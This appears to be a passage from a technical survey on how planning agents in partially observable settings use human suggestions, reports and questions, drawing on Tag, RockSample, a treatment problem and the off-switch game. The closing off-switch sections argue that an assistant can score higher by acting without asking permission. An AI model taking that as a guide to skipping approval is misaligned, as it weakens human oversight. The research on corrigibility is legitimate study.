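Suppose an agent with five possible actions is chasing an opponent that it can't see. It puts the probability that the opponent is to the west at 0.3 and to the north at 0.7, so it plans to go north. The human suggests "west". With τ = 0.75, the probability of that suggestion is 0.75 if the opponent is to the west and 0.25 / 4 = 0.0625 if it is to the north. The new probability of west is

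(0.3 × 0.75) / (0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.0625) = 0.225 / 0.26875 ≈ 0.84,

and the agent goes west. With τ = 0.5, the probability would have risen only to 0.63. With τ = 0.2, it would have stayed at 0.3, because all five suggestions would then be equally likely in every state.

An agent that simply obeyed would also go west, but it would still believe that the opponent was probably to the north, so without another suggestion it would likely turn back at the next step. A suggestion that agrees with the agent's belief is also informative. If the human had suggested "north", the agent's probability that the opponent was to the north would have risen from 0.7 to 0.97, though its next move would have been the same.

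The scaled rational estimate treats all mistakes as equally likely. The *noisy rational* estimate makes costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones:

$$P(x' \mid z) = \frac{\exp(\lambda\,Q(z,x'))}{\sum_a \exp(\lambda\,Q(z,a))},$$

where Q(z, a) is the expected reward from taking action a in state z and acting optimally afterwards. Higher values of λ (lambda) describe a more reliable human. In an example that Asmar and Kochenderfer gave in 2025, three actions are worth 5, 4 and 3. At λ = 0 the human picks each a third of the time. At λ = 1 the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and at λ = 5 the human almost always picks the best action.

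The meaning of λ depends on the scale of the rewards, so a value that suits one task can be badly wrong for another. In the treatment problem, where the right treatment typically adds 0.6 to the expected reward, a physician with λ = 1 would choose correctly only about 65% of the time.

### Tests in Tag and RockSample

Asmar and Kochenderfer tested both estimates in two standard POMDP problems. In Tag, the agent chases an opponent around a grid. It receives a reward of -1 for each move, 10 for a successful tag, and -10 for an attempt in the wrong cell. The agent knows its own position but sees the opponent only when both are in the same cell. The opponent moves away 80% of the time and otherwise stays put.

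In RockSample, a robot collects rocks on a grid. It knows where the rocks are but not which are good. The robot earns 10 points for collecting a good rock, loses 10 for collecting a bad one, and earns 10 for leaving through the exit. Its sensor can check a rock from a distance, but less accurately the further away the rock is. RockSample(7,8) has eight rocks on a 7 × 7 grid and no penalty for using the sensor. RockSample(8,4) has four rocks near the corners of an 8 × 8 grid and a 1-point penalty for each reading.

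A program that knew the true state suggested the action that the agent's own policy would choose if the agent also knew that state. The table gives the average reward and, in brackets, the average number of suggestions that differed from what the agent was about to do.

| Agent | Tag | RockSample(7,8) | RockSample(8,4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | −10.7 | 21.5 | 10.1 |
| Sees the full state | −1.7 | 28.4 | 16.7 |
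| Obeys every suggestion | −1.6 (3.7) | 28.5 (15.3) | 16.9 (8.4) |
| Obeys half of the suggestions | −6.8 (15.2) | 23.8 (15.1) | 12.7 (7.8) |
| Updates its belief, τ = 0.99 | −1.8 (3.1) | 27.4 (6.4) | 16.4 (2.8) |
| Updates its belief, τ = 0.5 | −3.6 (3.9) | 27.0 (7.8) | 16.3 (3.2) |
| Updates its belief, λ = 5 | −1.8 (3.2) | 27.5 (7.8) | 16.4 (4.6) |
| Updates its belief, λ = 1 | −2.4 (3.6) | 26.8 (10.6) | 16.2 (5.2) |

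An agent that obeys an all-knowing adviser acts as if it could see everything, so the second and third rows agree within the margin of error. An agent that instead used the suggestions to update its belief earned nearly as much with fewer of them. In RockSample(7,8), the agent with τ = 0.99 gained 5.9 of the 6.9 points available and needed 6.4 suggestions instead of 15.3.

The saving was much smaller in Tag, probably because the opponent keeps moving. A rock that is good now will still be good ten steps later, so a robot that has inferred the rock is good doesn't need another suggestion about it.

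The updating agents also lost less by being cautious than the obeying agents did. An agent that obeys half of the suggestions learns nothing from the other half, while an agent with τ = 0.5 discounts each suggestion but still learns something from it.

### Advisers who are sometimes wrong

An all-knowing adviser is the easiest case. Asmar and Kochenderfer also replaced a growing share of the suggestions with random ones. The agent that obeyed the suggestions did badly as that share rose. Agents that updated their beliefs still beat the unassisted agent when more than half of the suggestions were random.

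Another test in RockSample(8,4) varied how much the adviser knew about the rocks. The adviser used the agent's own policy, so it could contribute only extra information. When the adviser started out 75% sure of each rock's true quality, the agent with τ = 0.99 earned 14.6, compared with 16.5 with an all-knowing adviser. When the adviser started with no idea which rocks were good, it never disagreed with the agent, which earned 10.1, the same as without help.

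The 2025 paper by Asmar and Kochenderfer gives figures for a poor adviser, one that chooses by the noisy rational formula with λ = 1:

| Agent | Tag | RockSample(7,8) | RockSample(8,4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | −10.7 | 21.6 | 10.2 |
| Obeys every suggestion | −13.7 | 12.4 | 3.2 |
| Updates, wrongly assuming λ = 5 | −9.7 | 15.0 | 10.0 |
| Updates, correctly assuming λ = 1 | −8.0 | 23.6 | 13.1 |

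This adviser would perform worse than the agent in all three tasks, yet its suggestions helped in all three when the agent interpreted them correctly. The third row shows the effect of overestimating the adviser. In RockSample(7,8), an agent that did so scored 6.6 points lower than one with no adviser. The same paper later lets the agent learn λ from experience and choose when to request suggestions, each at a penalty.

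These advisers were imperfect in exactly the way the formula describes, but in one experiment in the 2025 paper, the adviser in Tag followed a crude rule instead. It named a direction only if the opponent was within two cells of the wall on that side and the agent was further away. Agents that interpreted its suggestions with the noisy rational formula scored between −7.4 and −9.1, compared with −10.8 without help. The formula can therefore be useful even when it is somewhat wrong about how the adviser chooses suggestions, at least when the advice points in the right direction.

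Suggestions are harder to use as evidence when the adviser is also unsure of the state. Suppose a human in RockSample suggests checking a rock with the sensor because she doesn't know whether it is good. An agent that knew the state would never need the sensor, so the scaled rational formula gives her suggestion the same low probability in every state. The suggestion therefore doesn't change the agent's belief or prompt it to gather more information.

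### How the method misreads the treatment problem's physician

The original physician in the treatment problem always picks the worse treatment. Suppose the hormone level is low, she suggests withholding the drug, and the agent uses the scaled rational formula with τ = 0.75. The agent would itself withhold the drug from patients who are cheerful and poor or unhappy and wealthy, so it raises the probability of each of these combinations from 0.25 to 0.375. But the patient actually has one of the other two combinations, whose probabilities fall to 0.125 each.

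With this belief, the agent expects withholding the drug to succeed

0.375 × (0.9 + 0.8) + 0.125 × (0.2 + 0.3) = 70%

of the time, against 40% for giving it. It follows her suggestion, and the true rate is 25%. The same thing happens at every visit, so the agent does exactly as badly as she does, and much worse than if it had ignored her.

The noisy rational formula shifts the agent's belief in the same wrong direction for any λ above zero, because it always gives better actions a higher probability. At λ = 0 the agent ignores the physician, which is the best it could do by learning λ from experience. The scaled formula can describe her behavior if τ is close to zero. With τ = 0.05, the agent would reverse her choice, with an expected success rate of 82%. But a designer would choose such a low value only after discovering how she behaves, and the lowest value in the published tests was 0.5.

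Asmar and Kochenderfer acknowledge that their method can cope with poor suggestions but not with malicious ones. The agent's belief moves towards whatever would make the suggestion sensible. The physician in the treatment problem means no harm, but her advice has the same effect on the agent's belief.

Each method suits a different situation. A hospital that works with the same few physicians for years can collect enough data to learn what their intentions imply, and would then benefit even from a physician who tends to favor the wrong action. A rescue robot that takes advice from whoever is nearby has no such data, so it has to start by assuming that people mean well and know roughly what they are doing.

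### What a suggestion leaves out

A human could instead tell the agent what she sees. If the physician said "cheerful and wealthy", an agent with the full model could look up the better treatment. Her poor judgement about treatments would no longer matter, but the agent would still rely on her to perceive the patient accurately. If she bases her suggestions on the state alone, a complete and accurate report of the state is at least as informative as her suggestion, in Blackwell's sense.

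A suggestion does not distinguish between states in which the human would choose the same action. In the treatment problem, this does no harm at the current visit, because those states call for the same treatment, but it can matter later. Suppose the patient's wealth persists and only mood changes between visits. The human's suggestion depends on the combination of wealth and mood, and because both moods are equally likely, the suggestion alone gives the agent no information about wealth. If she leaves after one visit, the agent still has to learn the patient's wealth slowly from outcomes, which it could have avoided if she had reported once that the patient was wealthy.

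In *Efficient Multiagent Planning via Shared Action Suggestions*, Asmar and Kochenderfer (2026) measured this loss in teams of programs. They note that their earlier method becomes less reliable when advisers act on uncertain beliefs. In the new method, each agent keeps a list of the beliefs its partner might hold, given what the partner might have observed. When the partner suggests an action for the team, the agent deletes every belief that would have led to a different suggestion. This narrows the partner's belief to a region but doesn't identify it exactly.

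Planning programs divide the space of beliefs into regions with a separate plan for each, and several plans can begin with the same action. The researchers therefore also tested agents that named the region instead of the action. The table compares the average rewards for two tasks, each with two agents:

| What the deciding agent knows | Two doors, one hiding a tiger | Mars rovers with a random start |
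|---|---|---|
| Its own readings only | 34.3 | 16.4 |
| Its own readings and its partner's suggestions | 58.5 | 19.8 |
| Its own readings and its partner's regions | 58.5 | 23.9 |
| Both agents' readings | 59.5 | 23.9 |

In the tiger task, suggestions were almost as good as sharing every reading. In the rover task, they gave less than half of the possible improvement, and naming the region of the planner's belief space recovered the rest. The partner's belief contained the missing information, but too many different beliefs led to the same suggestion. People can't name such a region, though they could give a reason for their suggestion.

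### When the agent has no variable for the report

Unlike a suggestion, a report can change an agent's beliefs only if the agent's model has a variable for what the report describes. *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) gives the example of an agent that prescribes a drug until a senior pharmacologist objects, because the patient carries a newly discovered gene that makes the drug harmful. If the agent's model has no variable for the gene, no state includes the gene and no recovery rate depends on it, so the statement "this patient has the gene" gives the belief update nothing to change.

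A full model would include the gene. But a hospital could easily have a smaller model that gives correct average recovery rates for each hormone level and has no variable for mood. A program with that model could use the physician's suggestion, because every suggestion names an action already in the model, but it couldn't use a report about mood until someone extended the model. After counterfactual randomisation, the added variable x′ stands in for whatever she noticed, even if nobody names it.

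Estimating the likelihood from the agent's own policy is riskier when the agent's model lacks a relevant variable. A pilot whose model left out terrain would have to explain the controller's "turn left" some other way, perhaps by concluding that the aircraft on the left had gone. The turn would still be correct, but the pilot would now hold a false belief. Asmar and Kochenderfer suggest that advice could help in this way when the agent's policy doesn't fit its environment, but they didn't test the idea.

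Suggestions can also reveal that a variable is missing from the agent's model. In the method of Innes and Lascarides, an expert watches the agent and occasionally says that a different action would have been better in the last step. The agent applies this advice to every situation that looks the same to it. If the expert later gives the opposite advice in one of those situations, the agent concludes that the two situations differ in some way it can't represent. It asks the expert which variable was different, adds that variable, and keeps its earlier estimates as a starting point for the larger model.

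In the treatment problem, such a conflict would appear quickly. The physician recommends each treatment to half of the patients with a low hormone level, so after five such visits there is a 94% chance that she has recommended both. The agent could not be sure what the conflict meant, since a physician who chose by flipping a coin would produce the same pattern. Innes and Lascarides rule out random advice by assuming that the expert knows the true model and never makes a mistake.

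One test of the method used a simulated robot that fetches coffee. The robot began with one of the task's six variables and one of its four actions, and learned the best policy with the expert's help. When the expert spoke up only after large losses, the robot typically never learned that it could take an umbrella, because it did well enough without one that the expert had no reason to mention it.

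## How far to trust the human and when to ask

In the Tag and RockSample tests, the agents that updated their beliefs needed a number for the adviser's reliability, which the designers set in advance. A hospital program starting work with a new physician has no such number. Asmar and Kochenderfer's 2025 method lets the agent estimate the adviser's reliability as it works and decide when to ask for a suggestion.

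### Reliability as another hidden variable

The agent considers five types of adviser, with λ equal to 0 (random suggestions), 1, 2, 5 or 10 (almost always the best action). The agent's belief covers every combination of state and type:

$$b'(z',\lambda') \propto P(x' \mid z',\lambda')\,P(o \mid z',x)\sum_{z,\lambda} T(z,x,z')\,P(\lambda' \mid \lambda)\,b(z,\lambda).$$

The new factor, P(λ′ | λ), is the probability that an adviser of type λ has become type λ′ since the last step.

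Take again the agent that puts the probability of its opponent being to the west at 0.3 and to the north at 0.7, and hears "west". When it knew that τ was 0.75, the probability of west rose to 0.84. Suppose it now gives even odds that the adviser is that reliable or is choosing among the five actions at random. The weights are:

| | Reliable adviser | Random adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent to the west | 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.1125 | 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.03 |
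| Opponent to the north | 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.0625 = 0.0219 | 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.07 |

Dividing by the total of 0.234 gives a probability of 0.61 that the opponent is to the west and 0.57 that the adviser is reliable. The probability that the adviser is reliable rises to 0.79 if the agent then finds that the opponent was to the west, and falls to 0.24 if the opponent was to the north.

If the adviser had said "north", the probability that she is reliable would have risen to 0.73 before the agent checked anything. An adviser therefore gains trust faster by confirming what the agent already believes than by correcting it, although only a correction changes what the agent does next.

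When agents received suggestions at every step without penalty, having to learn the adviser's type barely lowered their scores. In Tag and both versions of RockSample, agents that started with all five types as possibilities and treated reliability as fixed scored within 0.1 points of agents that were given the true λ.

People also get tired or distracted. Asmar and Kochenderfer allow for this with an agent that assumes the adviser has a 5% chance of changing type at each step. When they changed the adviser's reliability partway through a series of Tag trials, this agent recovered sooner than one that assumed a fixed type. But because of that assumption, it also loses most of what it has learned about the adviser within about 33 steps, roughly the length of one trial.

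### What it costs to ask

Asmar and Kochenderfer then gave the agent an extra action used only to ask for a suggestion. In Tag, the agent stands still while it asks, and the opponent may move away. Each simulation had 15 trials, so the agent could apply what it learned about its adviser to later trials. The table gives the average reward per trial, with the average number of questions in brackets.

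| Agent | Random adviser (λ = 0) | Poor adviser (λ = 1) | Very good adviser (λ = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | −10.8 | −10.8 | −10.8 |
| Assumes λ = 5 | −15.0 (21.6) | −11.7 (9.2) | −7.1 (3.2) |
| Assumes λ = 1 | −12.0 (2.3) | −10.8 (1.7) | −9.0 (1.2) |
| Learns λ, assumes it is fixed | −11.3 (0.33) | −11.0 (5.3) | −7.1 (3.0) |
| Learns λ, allows for changes | −12.6 (5.8) | −11.1 (6.4) | −7.2 (2.8) |

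With a random adviser, the agent that assumed λ = 5 took 85 steps to catch its opponent instead of 35. It probably kept asking because each meaningless answer contradicted the last. The agent that learned λ and assumed it was fixed averaged a third of a question per trial, or about five questions in the whole simulation. It scored half a point per trial less than an agent that never asks, which is roughly what it lost by finding out that the adviser was useless. The agent that allowed for changes in λ lost more points because it kept checking whether the adviser had improved.

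The poor adviser's suggestions raised the score from −10.7 to −8.0 when the agent could get them without using up a step. When each suggestion used up a step, even an agent that knew her exact reliability gained nothing.

### How caution can hide a good adviser

In RockSample(8,4), each request for advice lowered the score by 1 point, as did each sensor reading. The agents that learned λ never asked for advice, however good the adviser was. This helped them when the adviser was random, because an agent that assumed λ = 5 then scored only 3.2, compared with 10.2 without advice. But with a very good adviser, the agent that assumed λ = 5 scored 11.8, and the learning agents missed that gain.

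An agent can learn how good its adviser is only from her suggestions. If it initially believes a question isn't worth asking, it doesn't ask, so it gets no evidence and has the same belief at the next decision. An agent that trusts her too little may therefore never discover its mistake, while one that trusts her too much discovers it after a few questions.

The guessing game shows when this caution is a mistake. Suppose the two states are equally likely in every round, a suggestion costs 0.15, and the agent learns after each round whether the suggestion was right. The agent thinks there is a 25% chance that its adviser is right 90% of the time, and a 75% chance that she is guessing. It expects her next suggestion to be right

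0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 60%

of the time. That adds 0.10 to the expected reward, less than the price, so an agent that considers one round at a time never asks. If the adviser is in fact the good one, it forgoes 0.25 in every round.

With 100 rounds ahead, the agent should ask. It could request ten suggestions and keep asking only if at least eight were right. It would lose 0.5 points on average over those ten suggestions. A good adviser would pass this test 93% of the time and a guessing one 5% of the time, so the agent would gain about 4.7 points on average over the remaining 90 rounds. A planner that includes the adviser's type in its belief can account for this benefit, but it may still not ask if it discounts later rounds heavily or plans for only one task at a time.

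*Multi-Robot Allocation of Assistance from a Shared Uncertain Operator* (Costen, Gautier and colleagues, 2024) deals with the same problem in a team of robots that share a human operator of unknown skill. At each step, every robot bids for the operator's help according to how much it expects to gain, and the highest bidder gets it. Each robot plans as if it were the only one, so it ignores what the others would learn from watching the operator and bids too little for help that would mainly reveal the operator's skill. The researchers therefore added a bonus for reducing uncertainty about the operator, which improved the team's performance in simulations.

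### Oracles and people who may not answer

The oracle that Armstrong-Crews and Veloso studied always answers and is always right, so the agent can trust it completely. The agent only has to decide whether knowing its exact state is worth the fixed penalty for asking.

Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey (2011), in *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots*, replaced the oracle with the occupants of an office building. A robot that is unsure where it is can ask the person in the nearest office, who tells it its location but not where to go. Each person has a probability of answering, a probability of being right, and a penalty that the robot incurs for interrupting them. The penalty applies only if the person answers, so the robot can try people who are often out without being penalized when they are absent.

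Asking the same person again doesn't help, because they will repeat their answer, whereas the errors in repeated sensor readings can cancel out.

The robot also has to consider where people are when it chooses a route. Rosenthal and colleagues used a survey of when people were in their offices to plan a trip through a 37-office section of their building. The best plan took a longer route than necessary because more people along it were likely to be available.

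Another experiment used a robot that had to learn how often people answer, and that started by assuming nobody ever would. In a small simulated problem, the robot arrives at one of two places and is 75% sure which one. The right final move earns 10 and the wrong one loses 10, so a robot that never asks averages 5.

| Robot | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Acts at random in order to learn | −0.2 |
| Mixes random actions with its current best plan | 3.0 |
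| Always follows its current best plan | 4.7 |
| Knows from the start how people respond | 5.6 |

The robot that always followed its current best plan learned very slowly, because that plan contained no questions. The robot that mixed in random actions estimated that the two people answered 67% and 41% of the time; the true rates were 70% and 40%. Rosenthal and colleagues prefer the second robot because the first did badly whenever it started with the less available person. But the second robot earned less reward on average. Knowing how people respond raised the reward by only about 0.6 per trip compared with never asking, and the random actions reduced it by more than that.

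Even the successful learner can underestimate a person's availability. When nobody answers, a lost robot can't determine whose office it is outside, so it lowers its estimates for everyone who might have been there, including anyone who always answers.

### One question or the whole state

An oracle that reports the whole state may tell the agent much more than it needs, and a person in that role would have to find all of it out. In *Utilizing Human Feedback in POMDP Execution and Specification*, Hoelscher, Koert and colleagues compared full-state reports with questions about one object at a time. Their robot arm builds a tower from five boxes, each containing a hidden coin that shifts the box's centre of mass. The robot can locate the coin by stacking the box and seeing whether it falls, or by asking a person, who can open the box. The boxes and coins can be arranged in 933,120 ways.

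In simulation, with a person who always answered correctly, both kinds of question greatly increased the share of towers the robot finished, especially when a fall from even a small height ended the attempt. Asking for a report on the whole state always required the person to check every box. With targeted questions, the robot asked about fewer boxes when falls did less harm and tested the others itself, which took slightly more moves.

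The value of a targeted question depends on what it is about. In the treatment problem, when the patient's hormone level is low, the physician could tell the program any of the following:

| What the physician reports | Best chance of a healthy outcome |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.55 |
| The patient's mood | 0.55 |
| The patient's wealth | 0.60 |
| Mood and wealth | 0.85 |
| The treatment she intends to give | 0.85 |

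Knowing mood doesn't help without knowing wealth, because the right treatment depends on the combination. If each question carried a penalty of 0.1, a program that evaluated questions one at a time would ask about neither, even though asking about both would gain 0.30 for a total penalty of 0.20. Asking what she intends to prescribe would gain the same 0.30 with one question, provided the program knows how to interpret the answer.

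*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that if a fixed share of a user's tasks are ambiguous, an agent that never asks before acting keeps making mistakes at a constant rate, however long it works for that user. If it can ask k questions before each ambiguous task, and each question divides the remaining possibilities evenly into m groups, the chance of a mistake is at most m⁻ᵏ. With three yes-or-no questions, that is at most one in eight. But a question can rule out possibilities without helping the agent decide. In the treatment problem, a question about mood rules out half of the possible states but leaves the program just as unsure which treatment is better.

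### A limit on the use of advice

A designer can limit the number of questions instead of penalizing each one. In Asmar and Kochenderfer's version, the agent's state includes a count of its remaining questions, so it can save them for when they matter most. Zhang and Bareinboim's *hybrid agent* decides at each visit, before it knows what the physician intends, whether to use her advice or work alone. It may use advice for at most a fraction δ of the total time, with later visits counting for less because of the discount factor.

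The method for finding the best plan uses the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes each action, with or without advice, for each combination of hormone level and intention. The total reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, and the limit on advice is a simple condition on their sums. Linear programming, a standard method, could solve the problem if there were nothing else to consider.

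But the agent must not use information it hasn't asked for. Neither its decision to work alone nor the action it then takes can depend on the physician's intention. These conditions concern ratios between the unknown numbers, which makes the problem *non-convex*, meaning that the average of two permitted plans may not be permitted.

For example, suppose that under one plan the agent works alone and gives the drug to all of its 100 patients, and the physician would have given it to 80 of them. Under another plan, the agent gives the drug to none of its 100 patients, and she would have given it to 20. Neither plan uses her intentions. If we average the numbers, the agent gives the drug to 40 of the 50 patients she would have given it to and to only 10 of the other 50, which it could do only if it knew what she intended.

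Zhang and Bareinboim therefore use methods for polynomial optimisation, which are more demanding. The treatment problem does not need these methods, because the physician intends each treatment for half of the patients at each hormone level, whatever the agent has done before. Requiring the numbers for her two intentions to be equal is therefore enough, and this condition is linear.

Their simulation gave these results:

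| Limit on advice | Total reward | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 12,162 | 0% |
| 10% | 13,023 | 11% |
| 50% | 15,580 | 46% |
| 90% | 18,736 | 88% |
| No limit | 19,650 | 100% |

The gain is nearly proportional to how often the agent uses advice. The agent with the 10% limit used advice 12% of the time, perhaps because the limit applies to discounted time, and the agent with the 90% limit used it 88% of the time. A nearly proportional gain is expected because advice adds 0.30 to the chance of a healthy outcome at either hormone level. No visit is a much better time to ask than any other, so the experiment does not test whether the agent can pick the right moments. If advice mattered at only one visit in ten, and the agent could recognise those visits beforehand, a 10% limit would not reduce the gain.

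For the same reason, a penalty for each question would work very differently here. The agent would ask at every visit if the penalty were 0.2 and never ask if it were 0.4.

### Handing over control

Sometimes an agent needs a human to take over, not just to advise it. In *Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems*, Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein (2016) consider a car that can drive itself only on certain roads. Either the car or the driver is in control at any moment, and an attempt to switch can fail because the driver is distracted or time runs out.

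The car plans its messages to the driver by solving a small POMDP. The state includes the time remaining, the last message and the driver's condition, which the car observes only through imperfect sensors. If the driver doesn't respond, the car can pull over. A separate planner chooses the route, taking into account how likely each handover is to succeed. Wray and colleagues showed that the combined system can guarantee that whoever is in control is able to drive, and tested it on road maps of ten cities.

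Because a handover can fail, the car has to start asking the driver to take over early. If each message has an independent 60% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 94% with three messages and 99% with five. A car that waits until it needs help may have time for only one message.

Costen, Rigter and colleagues, in *Shared Autonomy Systems with Stochastic Operator Models*, point out that this model treats people as perfect drivers once they have taken over. In their example, a drone has to take good photographs. A human operator succeeds 90% of the time when alert and 30% when tired, while the autopilot succeeds 60% of the time. The system can't observe tiredness directly, so it infers it from the photographs. It should leave the operator in control as long as the operator is more likely to be alert than tired.

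Suppose the operator is alert with probability 0.8, and the next photograph is bad. If a bad photograph has probability 0.1 when the operator is alert and 0.7 when the operator is tired, the weights become 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for alert and 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 for tired. The probability that the operator is alert falls to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.14) ≈ 0.36, so the autopilot should take over. In simulations, a system that updated its estimate this way used less fuel than one that assumed the operator would tire after a fixed number of tasks.

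Once the autopilot takes over, the photographs provide no further evidence about the operator. This did no harm in the simulation, where a tired operator never recovered. A system for real operators would need to model the chance of recovery, or it might never hand control back.

Handing over control also means fully accepting the human's judgement, good or bad. In the treatment problem, a program would do worse by handing control to the original physician than by ignoring her.

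### Deciding when help is needed

Many systems ask for help when they are unsure what to do. *ASK in the Dark* (2026) examines this rule when part of the state is hidden. The agent runs its policy network several times with random parts switched off, and consults a small language model if the resulting action probabilities are too spread out.

This measures how unsure the agent is about which action to take, and the agent can be sure even when it lacks important information. In the treatment problem, the best unassisted policy always withholds the drug at a low hormone level. An agent that had learned this policy perfectly would never be uncertain or ask for advice, even though advice would raise the chance of a healthy outcome by 0.30. The choice of adviser also matters, because a language model that receives only the agent's observations has no new information about the hidden state.

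The household robot in *PACT* (2026) instead learns when to ask from rewards. It receives 1 for correctly acting without a question and −1 for wrongly doing so. A necessary question earns 1 − c and an unnecessary one −c, where c is the price of asking. If the robot is right without asking with probability p, acting alone earns 2p − 1 on average and asking earns 1 − p − c. It should therefore ask when

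p < (2 − c) / 3.

If asking carries a penalty of 0.2, for example, the robot should ask when it is less than 60% sure. A daily limit on questions applies only once the trained robot is in use, so the robot has no reason during training to learn to save questions for later in the day.

Both rules leave out how much the human would help. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) used records of simulated missions to train a robot that explores tunnels and other difficult terrain. The robot learned to estimate how much progress it would make alone and how much it would make after a human intervened. It mostly asked for help when it expected to make little progress alone. In those cases, it asked more often when it expected the human to be useful.

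The robot might have covered some of the ground recorded after an intervention without help. To check, the researchers replayed 40 simulated situations with and without help, and found that help added 7.7 square metres on average. In a trial with 20 people and a real robot, the learned rule produced an average of 10.7 alerts per ten-minute session, compared with 17.0 for a rule that raised an alert whenever the robot stopped making progress. The robot also explored more with the learned rule, covering 678 square metres compared with 596.

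### When several agents share one person

An agent may also be able to find the missing information itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies agents that can search old records, ask a person, or work on parts of the task that don't depend on the answer. For instance, a purchasing agent that doesn't know the longest acceptable delivery time might find it in earlier orders.

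Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. If there is a 60% chance that the answer is in the records, and a search finds it half the time when it is there, the first search has a 30% chance of success, the second 21% and the third 14%. In one example with these figures, the penalty is 1 for each period of delay, 0.1 for each search and 1 for each answer, and the person is available half the time. An agent with nothing else to do should ask immediately if the penalty for an interruption is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it is 3, and after three if it is 8.

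It can be better for an agent to ask sooner when it has other work to do, because it can do that work while it waits for an answer, whereas searching would delay the work. In another of their examples, adding one unit of other work raises the chance that the person has to answer, from 50% to 75%, even though the agent follows the best policy in both cases. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it decides when to ask.

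When several agents share one person, answering one delays the others. Suppose one agent has an urgent task and a 75% chance of finding its answer in the records, while a second has a less urgent task and a 10% chance. The person should answer the urgent agent first. But if a third agent also has a question, and only the person can answer it, it is better to start with the second agent, because the urgent agent can search the records in the meantime and will probably no longer need the person.

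No rule that scores each question separately can always put the questions in the best order. Wang and colleagues instead estimate how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, their method cut total costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules for when to ask, and came within 0.07% of the lowest possible cost on average.

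## Whether the agent or the human should make the decision

A human who sees something the agent doesn't can share it and let the agent decide, or she can decide herself. The value of her information doesn't settle which is better. In the treatment problem, the average is 0.823 if the program learns what the original physician intends and then decides, but 0.223 if the physician decides, even though she has the same information in both cases. With an expert who always picks the better treatment, it makes no difference who decides.

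The most exact work on this question comes from research on whether an AI system would let people switch it off.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes a robot whose only aim is to benefit a human, but which is unsure of U, the value of its next action to her. The robot can act at once, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for her to approve it or switch the robot off.

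Suppose U is 10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, and only the human knows which. Acting at once yields 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. Waiting yields 8 on average, because she stops the robot whenever the action would do harm. The difference of 4 is the value of her information, in Howard's sense. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human always chooses what is best for her, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could either help or harm her.

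The robot in this game is unsure about the human's preferences, whereas an agent with a full model knows the reward function. The paper points out that an agent that knows exactly what the human values may still "lack some key datum" that she has, and so choose something she knows to be disastrous. The calculation is the same whether the uncertainty about U comes from her preferences or from a hidden state.

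Whether the robot should wait also depends on how well the human chooses. If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, whatever the value of U, waiting yields 8 − 12e, and the robot should wait only if she is wrong less than a third of the time. If it were already 99% sure that the action was good, it should wait only if she was wrong less than about 2% of the time. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the child an off switch, because it has little doubt about what it should do and the child is a poor judge of its driving.

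These limits apply when her answer is binding. At an error rate of 40%, waiting yields 3.2, less than the 4 from acting at once. The loss comes only from handing over the decision, because a robot that could hear her answer and then choose for itself would disregard an answer this unreliable and still earn 4.

### When each sees something different

In the off-switch game, the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. Its two players share a payoff that both know, but each sees a different part of the state.

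In their main example, a human wants an assistant program to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has obtained some code for the job. It is either legacy code, which works on version 1.0, or modern code, which works on version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. The assistant can run the code, discard it for a payoff of 0, or ask the human for permission without telling her which type of code it has. Running the code has these payoffs:

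| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human has to give the same answer for both types of code. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2, so she approves. The overall average is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

The best pair of policies does considerably better. The assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, while the human answers as before, which gives an average of (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 7/4. The improvement comes entirely from version 1.0, where the human would refuse working legacy code if the assistant asked about it. On version 2.0, she would approve it anyway.

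| Arrangement | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| The assistant never asks | 0.50 |
| The assistant always asks | 1.00 |
| The assistant asks only about modern code | 1.75 |
| One of them tells the other everything, and the other decides | 2.00 |

An assistant may do best by sometimes bypassing a human, even one who is perfectly rational and has exactly the same goals. This could never happen in the original off-switch game.

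### When one side can decide everything

Garber and colleagues call a player's observations *redundant* if they add nothing about the state to what the other player has observed, which makes them a garbling of the other player's observations in Blackwell's terms. If the assistant's observations are redundant, it can always leave the decision to the human without lowering the best achievable payoff. If the human's are redundant, the assistant never needs to ask. Both results hold even if the player who decides doesn't know the whole state.

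The original off-switch game is a case of the first kind. In a case of the second kind, a physician bases every prescription on a laboratory result that the program also has, so the program can treat her patients without consulting her.

A player's observations also become redundant if she reports them to the other player. If the human tells the assistant which version she has, it runs the code only when the version matches the type of code, and the average payoff is (3 + 5) / 4 = 2. The average is also 2 if the assistant reports the type of code and the human decides. Garber and colleagues proved that if either player can pass on everything they have observed, the highest possible payoff can be reached with the other player making the decision.

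This symmetry holds only if the agent and the human want the same outcome and whoever decides makes the best use of the information. In the treatment problem, the program's observations add nothing to what the original physician knows, because she also sees the hormone level. The program still shouldn't leave the decisions to her, because she chooses badly. A program with a wrong model could do as much damage as she does, even if she gave it an accurate report.

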